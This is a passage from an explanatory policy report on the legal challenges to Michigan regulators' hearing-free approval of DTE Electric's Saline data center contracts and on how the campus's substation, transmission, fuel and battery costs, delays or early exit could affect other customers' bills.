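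The court sided with the Commission, reasoning that "mere approval and implementation of the contract, without more", would not raise anyone's rates. If Consumers later wanted to collect the money from other customers, it would have to ask in a rate case, where those customers would get a hearing. The court said this held even if the Commission had "expressly laid the groundwork" for a later increase.

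In its December 2025 order, the Commission read the decision broadly. It wrote that a contract that does not immediately change rates can be approved ex parte, even if it "could—or even likely will" lead the utility to ask for more revenue later. That reading easily covers the Saline contracts, because DTE Electric did not raise any rate when it signed them and needs a further decision from the Commission to recover the cost of the substation.

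The environmental groups say the facts are too different from those of the 1997 Upjohn case. Consumers maintained that Upjohn would still pay more than the variable cost of its power, so there might never have been a shortfall to recover. DTE Electric has already said it will spend hundreds of millions of dollars and seek to recover the money from all its customers. The groups argue that a future increase is therefore close to certain, while in 1997 it was only a possibility.

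The opponents make a similar point about a 1994 decision that the Commission also cited. That case concerned $200 million that Consumers Energy had earned above its allowed profit. Letting the utility spend some of that money on operations did not raise customers' costs, because they had already paid it.

The facts do differ, but the 1997 court asked what would cause the increase and found that approving the contract would not be enough. Its reasoning depended little on how likely the increase was. The groups reply that the court did not need its remark about laying the groundwork to decide the case, so later judges are free to disregard it. They may be right about that remark, but it is harder to disregard the court's main reason, which was that approving a contract is different from raising a rate.

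The difference in facts may also help the Commission. Upjohn's discount reduced the utility's revenue, while the Saline campus is expected to increase it. The Commission can argue that if the Upjohn contract could be approved without a hearing, the Saline contract should be too.

### The argument from *Rovas*

The opponents' other argument against the 1997 decision concerns how the court reached it. The judges found the Commission's reading of the statute reasonable and wrote that "we defer to the PSC's determination", without saying that the reading was the best one.

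In 2008, the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Rovas* that an agency's reading of a statute deserves "respectful consideration", but that courts must decide for themselves what the words mean. The environmental groups argue that the 1997 decision rests on a method that *Rovas* rejected.

The opponents cite a 1998 dissent as an example of how a judge would read the statute without deferring. The Court of Appeals had upheld another set of discounts for large customers because it considered the 1997 decision controlling. In her dissent, Judge Jansen wrote that Consumers had to show that an increase would not occur, and that it had instead prepared for one.

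*Rovas* helps the opponents, but it doesn't settle the case for them:

- The 1997 court also called the Commission's reading "consistent with the legislative intent". A court that owed the Commission no deference could still agree with it.
- The legislature moved the exception to its present place in the statute in 2016. The Commission could argue that lawmakers knew how the courts had read the words and chose to keep them.
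- A panel of the Court of Appeals normally has to follow the court's published decisions from November 1990 onward, unless the Supreme Court or a special panel has overturned them.

Because of this last rule, the environmental groups have asked the judges to find that the 1997 decision doesn't apply to these facts or, failing that, to state that they disagree with it. If the judges disagreed with the decision but still applied it, the Commission would win at first, but the full court could vote to have a special panel reconsider the precedent. The opponents could also ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

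### Whether the evidence had to be in the record

The environmental groups argue that even when the Commission may decide without a hearing, it must put its evidence in a record that a court can review. They cite a 2008 Michigan Supreme Court decision that limited judges to the agency's record in cases without a hearing, and a 2022 decision that the record must be complete enough to "facilitate meaningful appellate review". In the 2022 case, the court sent the case back to the agency to complete the record.

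Neither case is a close match. The first was about a set of administrative rules, and the second was about workers' compensation, which has its own provisions in the state constitution.

Michigan courts have also disagreed about how closely judges may review an agency's decision when the law did not require a hearing. Several rulings say judges should not weigh the evidence behind the decision at all. In 2019, some state Supreme Court justices wrote that judges must at least make sure there was some evidence. Two unpublished Court of Appeals rulings from 2024 still repeated the older rule. The groups say those rulings overlooked the 2019 opinions.

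If the court does look for evidence, the groups have a good case on the affordability benefit. Foley's public testimony gives costs for the substation and transmission upgrades, but the calculation that compares the campus's payments with all the added costs is in the missing model. His testimony does state the result, and the Commission could argue that this is some evidence.

The Commission badly needs the missing model to justify skipping the hearing if the court reads "result" to include later rate increases, but hardly needs it if the court asks only whether the approval itself raised rates. The Commission also relied on the affordability benefit to find that the contracts were in the public interest, so the lack of a model could weaken that finding even if the opponents lose on the statute.

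The environmental groups and the attorney general also accuse the Commission of departing without good reason from standards it had set for data center contracts six weeks earlier. As an example, the environmental groups cite the Commission's decision to accept a guaranty from a parent company as collateral.

### How the Commission and DTE Electric defend the approval

The Commission defends its approval first by relying on the 1997 decision. In that case, the attorney general argued that approval without a hearing would be lawful only if the utility and its shareholders always bore the contract's costs. The Commission says it met even this stricter test by requiring the campus or DTE Electric to cover every cost the campus causes. The opponents reply that the condition is too vague to guarantee that, and that a promise about costs cannot replace a hearing in any case.

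The Commission also relied on long practice, writing that it "routinely" handles special contracts ex parte when they meet the statutory test. The environmental groups say it gave no examples. In March 2026 the Commission used the same reasoning to approve the first three batteries.

When the opponents filed their briefs in August, Commission spokesman Matt Helms told Davidson (2026) that the Commission had already considered and rejected everything Nessel raised. He said the approval followed "decades of well-established legal precedent". DTE spokeswoman Jill Wilmot said the company had followed "the established regulatory process", which allows approval without a hearing.

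This defense's strongest point is that customers still have the right to a hearing on their rates, since Nessel and others can contest the cost of the substation in a rate case.

But a later hearing can't do everything an earlier one could, because by then DTE Electric will have built the equipment and the contracts will have fixed the minimum bill and the termination payment until 2045. Lee Shaver of the Union of Concerned Scientists said on the day of the vote that the time to protect customers was "before building a city-size data center, not after", according to ELPC.

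### Whether there was time for a hearing

The Commission had recently held a hearing on a similar subject. In February 2025, Consumers Energy applied for new data center terms and asked for ex parte approval. After several parties objected, the Commission opened an expedited contested case, according to the National Law Review. It ruled on 6 November 2025, the same day Nessel asked for a contested case in the Saline matter.

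The Consumers case took nine months from application to decision. On the same schedule, the Commission would have ruled on the Saline contracts around the end of July 2026, five months before the campus was due to start drawing power. This is only a rough estimate of the delay, because Consumers wanted a published tariff for all its future data center customers, whereas DTE Electric's contracts were with one customer.

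The batteries would have been a bigger problem. If DTE Electric had waited for that ruling and the first three battery projects had then taken 15 months, they would have started operating around November 2027, just before the data center reached full load. Construction financing might also have been harder to arrange. DTE Electric asked for approval by certain deadlines, but Nessel argues in her brief that outsiders could not confirm those deadlines because the relevant parts of the contracts were blacked out. The quotation appears in the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval of DTE’s Saline Data Center* (2026).

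### The denial of rehearing

Nessel and the environmental groups petitioned for a rehearing on 8 January 2026, and the Great Lakes Renewable Energy Association followed on 14 January. Nessel filed before DTE Electric had accepted the Commission's conditions. Her deadline and the utility's both fell 30 days after the December order, so she could not safely wait for its acceptance letter.

The Commission denied the petitions on 27 March. It found that the petitioners had no standing because they were not parties to the case. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since the Commission had kept them from becoming parties by deciding the case ex parte, over their objections, and rejecting their requests to join it. The Commission also said that it had already considered the issues they raised.

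The ruling on standing may not matter much in court. The statute on appeals lets any "party in interest" challenge a Commission order, and the environmental groups cite an unpublished 2013 decision that interpreted that term to include people who were not parties before the Commission.

### The appeals

Nessel, the three environmental groups and the Great Lakes Renewable Energy Association filed separate appeals. By August 2026, the court had combined Nessel's and the environmental groups' appeals into one docket, Nessel's press secretary told Davidson. The environmental groups have asked for oral argument. The appeals were apparently still undecided in early December 2026, so a ruling may well come after the campus starts drawing power.

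The opponents must show by "clear and satisfactory evidence" that the orders were unlawful or unreasonable. That standard is demanding for disputes about facts but less of an obstacle on the meaning of the statute, which the judges will decide for themselves.

On 30 October 2026, Nessel also challenged the approval of DTE Electric's contracts for Google's campus in Van Buren Township, as announced in the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Challenges MPSC Approval of DTE’s Google Data Center Contracts* (2026). Law360's *Mich. AG Challenges Google Data Center Power Deal Approval* reports that she asked the Commission to impose stronger protections for other customers or reject the deal. A ruling on the Saline contracts could affect how the Commission handles similar deals in the future.

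### What a reversal would mean for the contracts

If the opponents won, the Commission would probably have to hold a contested case on contracts the companies are already carrying out. The court would not need to undo past sales of electricity, since the campus will pay the ordinary Rate D11. Deciding what terms would apply during the hearing would be harder.

The court could leave the approval in place until the Commission finished. That would cause the least disruption, but the environmental groups have asked the judges to vacate, or cancel, the orders. If the judges did so, the special contracts would lack the approval that the Commission's rules require. Green Chile Ventures could perhaps take ordinary service under Rate D11 in the meantime, because it already qualifies for that rate.

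If the court canceled the Commission's order and Green Chile Ventures took ordinary service, other customers could be worse off than under the present arrangement. Ordinary service has a lower minimum bill and no large termination payment, and Green Chile Ventures might not have to pay for the batteries. The Commission's conditions could also lapse, because they are part of the order. Green Chile Ventures and DTE Electric might still agree to follow the contracts, because Oracle needs the power and DTE Electric needs someone to pay for the batteries.

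The Commission approved the first three batteries in March because they fit the storage agreement it had approved in December, so canceling the December order would weaken the basis for the March one. DTE Electric expects the batteries to be running by mid-2027 and will have spent most of the money for them by then. If the storage agreement fell through, section 2.4 of the supply agreement could require the companies to renegotiate, and might let DTE Electric cut the amount of power it has to deliver.

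The companies may have planned for a reversal. The storage agreement's conditions for taking effect are not public, but they might include a clause about appeals.

After a new hearing, the Commission could approve the same contracts again, this time with the model in evidence and DTE Electric's witnesses under oath. It could also demand more collateral or make the campus pay for its own substation. But its bargaining position would be weaker than in 2025, because rejecting the contracts would now disrupt the electricity supply to a finished data center.

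## Which costs reach other customers' bills

Neal Foley's testimony for DTE Electric lists five costs that the campus will add: batteries, fuel and purchased power, transmission upgrades, a new substation, and renewable generation. According to a table in the testimony, Green Chile Ventures will offset each one, but it "pays full cost" only for the batteries. For the other four, it pays a charge that it shares with other customers.

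Other customers will therefore pay part of the cost of serving the campus. They will pay less than they would without the campus only if it takes over a larger amount of the costs they pay now.

| Added cost | Investment | First-year cost | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation | $300 million, less $40 million from the landlord | About $35 million | Distribution charges |
| Transmission upgrades | About $200 million | About $30 million | Power supply surcharge |
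| Fuel and purchased power | None | Not published | Power supply surcharge |
| Renewable generation | Not yet decided | Not published | Power supply surcharge |
| Batteries | Up to 1,383 MW | Depends on the projects | Green Chile Ventures' own bill |

### Why Green Chile Ventures does not pay for the substation directly

DTE Electric normally charges a new customer for its connection to the grid, but first subtracts an allowance based on the customer's expected load. The idea is that a large customer will repay the utility through its later bills. The rule is:

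customer's direct payment = cost of the connection − allowance

Foley put Green Chile Ventures' allowance at about $760 million. The substation should cost $300 million, which is less than the allowance, so Green Chile Ventures will pay nothing for it directly. DTE Electric will instead ask the Commission to add the cost, minus the landlord's $40 million, to its rate base, and all customers will pay for it through their distribution charges.

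The allowance comes to about $550 per kilowatt of the campus's load, two and a half times the substation's cost of about $217 per kilowatt. The rule may work well for a small factory at the end of a long line, where the connection can easily cost more than the allowance, but a campus this big can connect for much less per kilowatt.

Other customers could also have to pay for cost overruns, because the landlord's contribution is fixed and Green Chile Ventures would owe nothing directly until the cost passed $760 million. If the substation cost 20% more than expected, the extra $60 million would add about $7 million to the first-year cost in general rates.

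On the other hand, the $35 million may be slightly too high. Foley gave it as the first-year revenue requirement for an investment of $300 million. If he had not yet subtracted the landlord's $40 million from that, the figure would be nearer $30 million.

DTE Electric argues that it is following its existing policy, which it has not proposed to change for this customer. That answers a charge of favoritism, but it doesn't support the company's broader public claim, reported by Finch (2026) in *DTE Rate Case Puts Saline Data Center Claims Back In Spotlight*, that data centers must pay the full cost of the lines and equipment that serve them. Foley testified that under the policy Green Chile Ventures would not be "directly responsible for any costs" of the substation. The public claim is true only if it means that the campus's total payments will exceed the total cost of serving it.

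### How the transmission upgrades reach bills

The cost of the transmission upgrades reaches customers in two steps. First, the owner of the high-voltage lines charges DTE Electric under methods approved by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate transmission. DTE Electric then divides its bill among its customers under methods approved by the Michigan commission and collects it through the power supply surcharge.

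Green Chile Ventures will pay part of the $30 million first-year cost. Its share depends on whether one measures by energy, as the surcharge does, or by peak demand, as the Commission's formula for customer classes does. Using the earlier estimates of the campus's share of each:

| Measure | Campus's share | Campus pays | Others pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 21% | $6.3 million | $23.7 million |
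| Peak demand | 12% | $3.6 million | $26.4 million |

By the energy measure, a household that uses 600 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about 30 cents a month toward the upgrades.

The campus will also pay the same share of DTE Electric customers' existing transmission costs. Other customers gain if that contribution is larger than what they pay for the upgrades. They would break even if existing transmission costs were about $113 million a year by the energy measure, or $220 million by the peak measure. With 2.3 million customers, DTE Electric probably pays more than either amount, so the campus may well lower other customers' transmission costs overall.

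DTE Electric has not publicly claimed that the campus's transmission payments would exceed the cost of the upgrades, as the Michigan Environmental Council, Natural Resources Defense Council, and Sierra Club point out. Foley said only that DTE Electric "considered" the upgrades when it estimated the overall benefit.

### Fuel and purchased power

Green Chile Ventures' surcharge payments will rise and fall with its electricity use, but they may not match the cost of supplying that electricity. A utility generally runs its cheapest plants first, so the extra energy for a new customer tends to come from more expensive plants or from the market. The surcharge is based on the average cost of all the energy, so other customers pay part of the difference between that average and the cost of the extra energy.

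Suppose DTE Electric's existing customers use 45 terawatt-hours a year at an average cost of $30 per megawatt-hour, and the campus's 12.1 terawatt-hours cost $40 per megawatt-hour. These prices are invented.

| | Before the campus | With the campus |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $1,350 million | $1,834 million |
| Average per megawatt-hour | $30.00 | $32.12 |
| Paid by existing customers | $1,350 million | $1,445 million |
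| Paid by the campus | $0 | $389 million |

The campus causes $484 million in costs and pays $389 million, so existing customers pay the other $95 million. Existing customers would pay about $9.5 million more a year for each dollar per megawatt-hour that the campus's energy costs above the existing average.

The Commission's class formula, which gives peak demand a 10% weight, would shift slightly more cost to other customers, because the campus's share would be about 20% instead of 21%. Peak demand is given weight because energy is usually most expensive at peak times, and the campus's share falls because a steady customer adds less to the peak than to total use.

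A loss on fuel would not necessarily leave other customers worse off overall. DTE Electric's estimate of an almost $300 million benefit already includes the cost of the additional fuel and purchased power. But the company did not publish the prices it used, and an error of $10 per megawatt-hour in the price of the campus's energy would change the estimated benefit by about a third.

### The effect on market prices

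The campus could also raise the price of power that DTE Electric would have bought anyway. In MISO's market, the most expensive plant needed in a given hour generally sets the price for all power sold that hour. Adding 1,383 MW of demand will sometimes require MISO to call on a more expensive plant.

ABATE, which represents large industrial customers, has raised this objection. The environmental groups repeat it in their appeal brief, where they say the surcharge is likely to increase but do not estimate by how much.

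The effect on DTE Electric's customers is probably smaller than the change in the market price would suggest. The utility sells the output of its own plants into the market and buys the power its customers use. A higher price raises both its sales revenue and its purchase costs, so customers are affected mainly by the cost of the power it buys beyond what it generates. For each terawatt-hour of that extra power, an increase of $1 per megawatt-hour costs $1 million.

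That protection will weaken if the utility doesn't add enough generation to match the campus's demand, because it will then have to buy more power. Foley's list of costs in the benefit estimate covers fuel and purchased power "to serve the Customer's load". Read literally, the list leaves out any increase in the price of power for other customers.

### DTE Electric's published comparison

The best public evidence on other customers' bills is DTE Electric's November 2025 table comparing rates with and without the campus. According to the environmental groups, the table includes a $39.73 million increase in the distribution "revenue deficiency", the gap between what the utility needs to collect and what its current rates bring in. They attribute $35 million of the increase to the substation and the rest to taxes.

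If the Commission divided that amount as it divided the February 2026 rate increase, a typical household would pay about 81 cents more a month for distribution. DTE Electric says that once the campus is at full load, production costs for every customer class will fall by more than distribution costs rise.

The distribution figure is odd in one respect. It is about equal to the entire first-year cost of the substation, as if the campus itself would contribute nothing to distribution. But Green Chile Ventures must pay a distribution demand charge. At the minimum bill, a charge of about $2.64 per kilowatt-month would cover the $35 million:

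$35 million ÷ (1,106,400 kilowatts × 12) ≈ $2.64

That is only 15% of the $17.20 that the company will pay for all three demand charges. Perhaps its distribution charge is much lower, since utilities often charge less to customers who connect at high voltage and don't use neighborhood lines. Or the table may show the increase for the whole system before subtracting the campus's payments, in which case existing customers would pay less than $39.73 million. The environmental groups report that DTE Electric expects the campus's distribution payments to eventually exceed the substation's yearly cost, which fits the second explanation better.

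The claim about production costs is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because the table omits the inputs and formulas.

### Retail open access customers

Retail open access customers face the clearest loss, because they will pay the higher distribution charges but won't benefit from the lower production costs. Their total loss is probably small, because Michigan limits this group to 10% of a utility's sales. If they paid a tenth of the $39.73 million, they would lose about $4 million a year. Their actual share is likely to be lower, because many of them are large businesses, and households pay for much of the local distribution system.

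Other customers may also help pay for the transmission upgrades, through suppliers that use the same high-voltage lines. But those suppliers could benefit if the campus's load spread the cost of the lines more widely.

The group could grow, because the campus at full load would raise the 10% limit by about 1.2 terawatt-hours a year. Customers who left DTE Electric under the higher limit would lose their share of the production saving, but they would presumably leave only if another supplier offered a better price.

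### What happens if rates rise before the load arrives

Other customers could lose for a time if DTE Electric put the substation into rates before the campus was paying much. The Commission sets rates using a forecast of costs and sales, so the outcome depends on what the forecast includes:

- If it includes both the substation and the campus's load, the campus's expected payments hold down everyone's rates. Should the load then arrive late, DTE Electric collects less than it planned and its shareholders normally absorb the loss until the next rate case.
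- If it includes the substation but little of the load, other customers pay for the substation from the start. Should the load arrive early, DTE Electric collects more than it needs unless the Commission makes it return the excess.

Each 100 MW of contracted capacity brings in at least $16.5 million a year at 2025 rates. The forecast would need to include an average of about 240 MW to offset the $39.73 million. That is 17% of the campus's maximum, so a forecast based on the original schedule should be enough.

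If rates included the substation and transmission upgrades for a year in which the data center used almost no electricity, other customers would pay about $65 million, or roughly $16 for a typical household. DTE Electric's table assumes full load, so it cannot rule this out. The environmental groups argue that the utility never showed that the data center would start using power before distribution charges rose.

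### Whether Michigan law prevents a subsidy

DTE Energy's main public reply to these concerns is that a subsidy would be illegal. Its customer page, *Protecting Customers, Powering the Future*, cites the conditions of the state's sales and use tax exemption for data centers and Michigan's rules on cost of service as protections. State Senator Jeff Irwin, an Ann Arbor Democrat who wants more of the evidence made public, also told Finch that state law bars the Commission from subsidizing data centers with residential customers' money.

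The cost-of-service rule is less protective than it sounds. The statute requires rates "equal to the cost of providing service to each customer class", as quoted in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits of Sherman and Schuster* (2026), filed for clean energy business groups in DTE Electric's current rate case.

Under that wording, the cost of serving a class is whatever the Commission's formulas assign to it. If those formulas spread the cost of the Saline substation across all classes, households' share counts as part of the cost of serving households. The rates would then comply with the statute even though one customer caused the expense.

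Second, the rule applies to customer classes, not to individual customers. Sherman gives the example of households with electric heat, which can pay more than they cost to serve because the Commission sets residential rates for a class whose demand peaks in summer. Green Chile Ventures will likewise share Rate D11 with factories and other large customers. If the campus cost more to serve than the average D11 customer, those businesses could pay the difference, and households would be unaffected.

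DTE Energy's other public answers are not fully consistent with its testimony. In a question-and-answer sheet for customers, DTE Energy says data centers will pay for all the additional assets needed to serve them, including renewable energy and batteries. For Saline, this is true of the batteries, but Foley testified that DTE Electric would recover the cost of new renewable generation through the surcharge, which other customers also pay.

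### How the 2026 rate cases treat the campus

DTE Electric's rates have risen for reasons that have little to do with the campus. The Commission approved an increase of $217 million a year in 2025 and another of $242.4 million in February 2026, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *MPSC Approves $242.4 Million DTE Electric Rate Hike* (2026). The second increase was 58% less than the utility had requested. It raised the average customer's monthly bill by 4.6%, according to Axios' *DTE files new $474M rate hike request* (2026).

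These increases total about $460 million a year. The campus is unlikely to account for much of that. A case that ended in February 2026 would have begun around April 2025, six months before the companies signed the Saline contracts, and the money went mainly to grid upgrades and tree trimming.

The rate case DTE Electric filed in April 2026 is the first in which the campus matters. The utility is asking for another $474.3 million a year, which would raise residential rates by 9.7% and rates overall by 7.6%. It expects a decision in late February 2027. Finch reported that DTE Electric attributes most of the request to grid reliability and power generation.

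It is unclear how much of the request, if any, pays for the Saline substation. Even the full $39.73 million in DTE Electric's table would be about 8% of the total. The request would not include the transmission upgrades, because the utility recovers their cost through the surcharge. The campus's expected payments reduce the request to the extent that DTE Electric included them in its forecast. Any increase in a household's bill in March 2027 will therefore pay mostly for other things.

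That could change in later cases, as DTE builds more for data centers. In its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (April 2026), DTE Energy said that its investment plan already included the Oracle campus and treated Google's as an addition. So the 30% increase in the plan that followed in November probably has more to do with later projects than with Saline's substation.

DTE also plans to sell DTE Vantage, a business outside its regulated utilities, to help pay for the grid and data center growth (Allnutt, 2026, *DTE to sell non-utility business to fund grid upgrades, data center growth*). The sale would give DTE cash to invest, but customers would still pay a return on whatever DTE added to the rate base.

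The cost of the batteries will also go through rate cases, even though Green Chile Ventures pays for them. Foley testified that DTE Electric would propose adding the batteries it owns to the rate base and then subtract what it collects under the energy storage agreement. The two amounts should cancel out in total, but they might not for each customer class if the Commission divided the cost and the credit differently. For example, if households bore 45% of a $57 million yearly cost but received 40% of the credit, they would pay almost $3 million a year more than they were credited, and other classes would gain that amount.

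Foley recognized this problem and said DTE Electric would work with the Commission's staff so that there was "no shifting of costs from one customer class to another". The Commission has left the method to a later case.

### The attorney general's proposals

In August 2026, Attorney General Dana Nessel's office filed testimony arguing that the Commission should limit DTE Electric's rate increase to $134.5 million and the residential increase to 2%. The office also criticized the large-customer studies that the utility filed in the case. Nessel warned that DTE was preparing to obscure data center costs and spread them among existing customers, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Seeks to Slash DTE's $474 Million Rate Hike Request* (2026).

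Her office had asked DTE Electric whether its methods would prevent cost shifting, and the utility replied that the term was unclear and ambiguous. That reply is hard to take at face value, because Foley had used almost the same words as the question in his testimony ten months earlier. But it is not evidence that costs will shift, since lawyers often object to the wording of such questions.

Nessel wants the Commission to put large data centers in a rate class of their own. The centers would pay directly for all the generation, transmission and distribution they make necessary, as well as a share of the existing system. DTE Electric would have to track every resource it added because of them.

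A separate class would keep other D11 customers from subsidizing the campus, and direct assignment would take the substation out of general rates. Both changes would be harder to apply to fuel, because no one can trace the campus's power to particular plants, and neither could undo a rise in the market price. It is uncertain how the Commission could apply a new class to Saline, since the contract puts the campus on Rate D11 and lets only Green Chile Ventures request a switch. The Commission can still revise Rate D11.

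*Making Energy More Affordable in Michigan* (Knight, Kallay et al., 2026), a study by the consulting firm Synapse Energy Economics, also proposes allocating data center costs more fairly, as part of a set of policies for DTE's territory. It estimates that the whole set could save residential customers $1.6 billion from 2027 to 2030, with savings of $225 per household in 2030. Because these savings come from several policies, they do not show how much data centers will cost households.

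### Customers of other Michigan utilities

The Commission's conditions and DTE Electric's estimates cover only DTE Electric's customers. People served by Consumers Energy, a city utility or a rural cooperative will get none of the affordability benefit, because Green Chile Ventures will not help pay for their power plants and lines. They could still pay more through the regional market they share with the campus.

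The campus should raise energy prices only modestly across the region, because it will add a little over 1% to MISO's peak demand of around 120,000 MW. Prices in Michigan could rise by more than the regional average when the transmission lines into the state are full. As with DTE Electric, the utilities most exposed are those that buy much of their power instead of generating it.

Capacity could be a bigger concern for the first year or two. Until all the campus's batteries are running, DTE Electric may have to buy capacity in the zone it shares with most of the Lower Peninsula. Heavy buying could raise the price in MISO's yearly auction. A small utility that buys 100 MW there would pay an extra $365,000 a year for each $10 increase in the price per megawatt-day. The increase would have little effect on utilities that own enough capacity.

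Transmission costs could raise or lower other customers' bills. Other utilities that use the same owner's lines will share the cost of the upgrades, but the campus will share the cost of the existing lines. MISO divides the cost of some large regional lines among utilities according to energy use, so the campus will increase DTE Electric's share and slightly reduce the other utilities' shares.

### The data that would settle the question

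Most of the uncertainty comes from missing numbers that DTE Electric has or will soon have. To work out who gains and who loses, an outside analyst would need:

- the cost-of-service studies with and without the campus, in working form, for each year from 2027 instead of only at full load
- the results for each customer class, with retail open access customers and the other D11 customers shown separately
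- the final cost of the substation, the date it enters rates, and the campus load in the forecast used to set those rates
- DTE Electric's yearly transmission costs and the campus's share of them
- an hour-by-hour estimate of fuel costs and market prices with and without the campus, including the effect on power that DTE Electric would have bought anyway
- the method for crediting Green Chile Ventures' battery payments to each class.

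Commission spokesman Matt Helms told Finch that the Commission must review any cost before a utility can recover it from customers, and that rate case filings are public. The current case should provide some of these figures, because the Commission ordered DTE Electric to file new cost-of-service studies in it and the other parties can question the utility's witnesses. Actual fuel costs and payments will take longer to become public. DTE Electric will report the benefit it has achieved each year, but unless the Commission unseals those reports, the public will have to work out the benefit from later rate and surcharge cases.

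## What happens if the campus is late, underused or abandoned

DTE Electric's estimate of lower bills assumes that the campus opens, reaches full use and keeps operating. If it doesn't, other customers will depend on the minimum bill and the termination payment for protection. Neal Foley, testifying for DTE Electric, put the minimum bill at about $230 million a year and said the utility would collect it for ten years "even if the Customer's load is zero".

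Foley named three kinds of investment that could become stranded costs: the substation, the transmission upgrades, and any renewable plants that DTE Electric adds because of the campus. To compare them with the payments, some assumptions are necessary:

- The substation costs $260 million after the landlord's contribution and the transmission upgrades cost $200 million. Customers pay both off evenly over 40 years.
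- DTE Electric adds 1,800 MW of solar, as in its own model, at $1.5 million per megawatt. Customers pay off the $2.7 billion total over 30 years.

The 40 years, the 30 years and the price of solar are guesses, because DTE Electric has not published its own figures.

### A 12-month delay

Green Chile Ventures can delay its load by up to a year without penalty, which also delays the minimum bill. If the load were due to rise steadily through 2027 and the company delayed all of it by a full year, DTE Electric would lose about $115 million in minimum charges in each of 2027 and 2028. It would never recover that $230 million, because the contract would still end in February 2045.

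Other customers could also pay about $65 million for the substation and transmission upgrades during the year of the delay, depending on the forecast used to set their rates.

The ten-year commitment runs from the date of full load, so a delay does not weaken it. A one-year delay would move its end from December 2037 to December 2038.

Green Chile Ventures would also have a reason to avoid delay, because it must start paying for each battery when it begins operating, even if the campus is empty. The first three batteries would cost the company about $57 million a year before market revenue.

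The company cannot delay beyond 12 months, so it would owe the minimum on the full 1,383 MW from December 2028 at the latest, even if the computers had not arrived. It is unclear what it would owe if the campus never took any power, because the contract term begins when the campus first receives service, and most of the rules on starting service are missing from the public copy.

### Full load never reached

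If Oracle filled only half the campus, Green Chile Ventures would still pay $230 million a year in demand charges, about three and a half times the first-year cost of the substation and transmission upgrades. DTE Electric would also buy less fuel.

The power supply surcharge is the weak point because the campus pays it only on the energy it uses. At half load, the campus's share of DTE Electric's energy sales would fall from about 21% to 12%. For every $100 million of transmission and renewable costs in the surcharge, the campus would pay $12 million instead of $21 million.

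In the extreme case, DTE Electric builds all 1,800 MW of solar and the campus then uses no power. If solar costs as much per year as the substation does for each dollar invested, the solar farms would cost $315 million in the first year. They might produce $118 million worth of electricity, assuming that they ran at a quarter of their maximum on average and the power was worth $30 per megawatt-hour. The result would be:

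$230 million − $65 million − ($315 million − $118 million) = −$32 million

Other customers would lose about $32 million a year, which is small for a project of this size. But if DTE Electric had built the 3,247 MW in its higher scenario, the loss would be about $190 million. The utility could limit this loss by adding solar in stages and stopping if the load didn't appear.

### Leaving after four years or thirteen

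If Green Chile Ventures left four years after reaching full load, it would owe 72 months of minimum charges, or about $1.4 billion. If it left after thirteen years, it would owe 24 months, or about $460 million. The table compares these payments with what customers would still owe on the equipment, and includes the case where the contract runs its full term.

| Contract ends | Termination payment | Unpaid cost of substation and transmission | Unpaid cost of 1,800 MW of solar |
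|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2031, four years after full load | $1.4 billion | $410 million | $2.3 billion |
| Late 2040, thirteen years after full load | $460 million | $310 million | $1.5 billion |
| February 2045, at the end of the term | $0 | $260 million | $1.2 billion |

In both early exits, the payment covers the substation and the transmission upgrades. The solar farms are harder to judge because they would keep producing electricity and renewable energy credits, so only part of their cost would be lost. The rest of the payment could cover a loss of about 41% on the solar farms in 2031, but only about 10% by 2040.

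Customers are least protected if the contract runs its full term. Green Chile Ventures could then leave in February 2045 without paying anything, while customers still owed about $260 million on the substation and transmission upgrades. It must give 24 months' notice if it wants to stay, so DTE Electric would know by February 2043 whether to look for another user.

Another data center operator might want a site with a 1,383 MW connection, in which case little of that money would be lost. But if Oracle left because demand for AI computing had collapsed, other companies probably wouldn't want the site either.

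The supply agreement names ITC Holdings and its affiliates as the transmission owner. ITC could keep charging DTE Electric for the upgrades after the campus closed.

### The batteries after an exit

Green Chile Ventures cannot choose to leave the energy storage agreement, so it would still have to pay for the batteries if it gave up the campus. If all 1,383 MW of batteries were running by the end of 2027 at the average cost of the first three projects, the company would owe roughly $2.6 billion in remaining battery charges in late 2031, before subtracting any market revenue. The termination payment would bring the total cost of giving up the campus then to about $4 billion. By late 2040, that total would fall to about $900 million.

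This is good protection for other customers, and it makes an early exit unlikely as long as Oracle can pay.

### Who would receive the termination payment

Foley said the termination payment would reduce what other customers have to pay toward the system. He did not explain how the payment would reach them. His list of ways the contracts will enter rate cases includes the campus's expected load, the cost of the batteries and the payments for them, but not a termination payment.

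The Commission would probably have to decide how to use the payment. It could pay down the cost of the substation or return the money to customers over several years. If the payment arrived between rate cases and the Commission did nothing, DTE Electric might keep some of it. The condition that the campus must cover its own costs would give the Commission a reason to act.

Even if customers received the whole payment, their rates could rise after the campus left because it would no longer help pay for existing power plants and lines. A payment of 24 months' charges would replace that contribution for only about two years.

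### What DTE Electric could collect after a default

All these figures depend on somebody paying. Green Chile Ventures is a subsidiary that leases its site, and it can pledge the supply agreement to its lenders. If it went bankrupt, it might have few assets left for DTE Electric to claim. OpenAI, which will use the computers, doesn't owe DTE Electric anything.

The parent guaranty is therefore the main security. If Green Chile Ventures failed to pay, DTE Electric could demand the money from the guarantor. The guaranty works well if Oracle is financially healthy and has abandoned the campus, but poorly if Oracle is insolvent too. DTE Electric would then probably be one unsecured creditor among many. If those creditors received 40 cents on the dollar, DTE Electric would recover $560 million of a $1.4 billion termination payment.

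A letter of credit would help in that situation because a bank would owe the money. DTE Electric can require one only if the parent's credit rating is low enough, and the rating that triggers the requirement is not public. If DTE Electric had to wait for a downgrade, Oracle would need the letter just as banks were becoming less willing to provide it.

A company other than Oracle may be the guarantor. The Michigan Environmental Council, Natural Resources Defense Council, and Sierra Club say the contracts also allow a guaranty from "another Affiliate of Customer", and that DTE Electric gave no assessment of any other company's finances.

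### The Commission's earlier ruling on parent guaranties

Six weeks before it approved the Saline contracts, the Commission ruled on the same kind of security in a Consumers Energy case. The utility had inquiries from data centers that could together use more than 15 gigawatts, and it wanted standard terms for them. Its largest customer on the rate in question used only 28 megawatts (Michigan Public Service Commission, 2025).

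The Michigan Public Service Commission insisted on a contested case because data centers have "unique and significant cost implications" and it wanted an evidentiary record. That record had 12 witnesses, 114 exhibits and more than 1,000 pages of transcript, according to the Commission's order of 6 November 2025.

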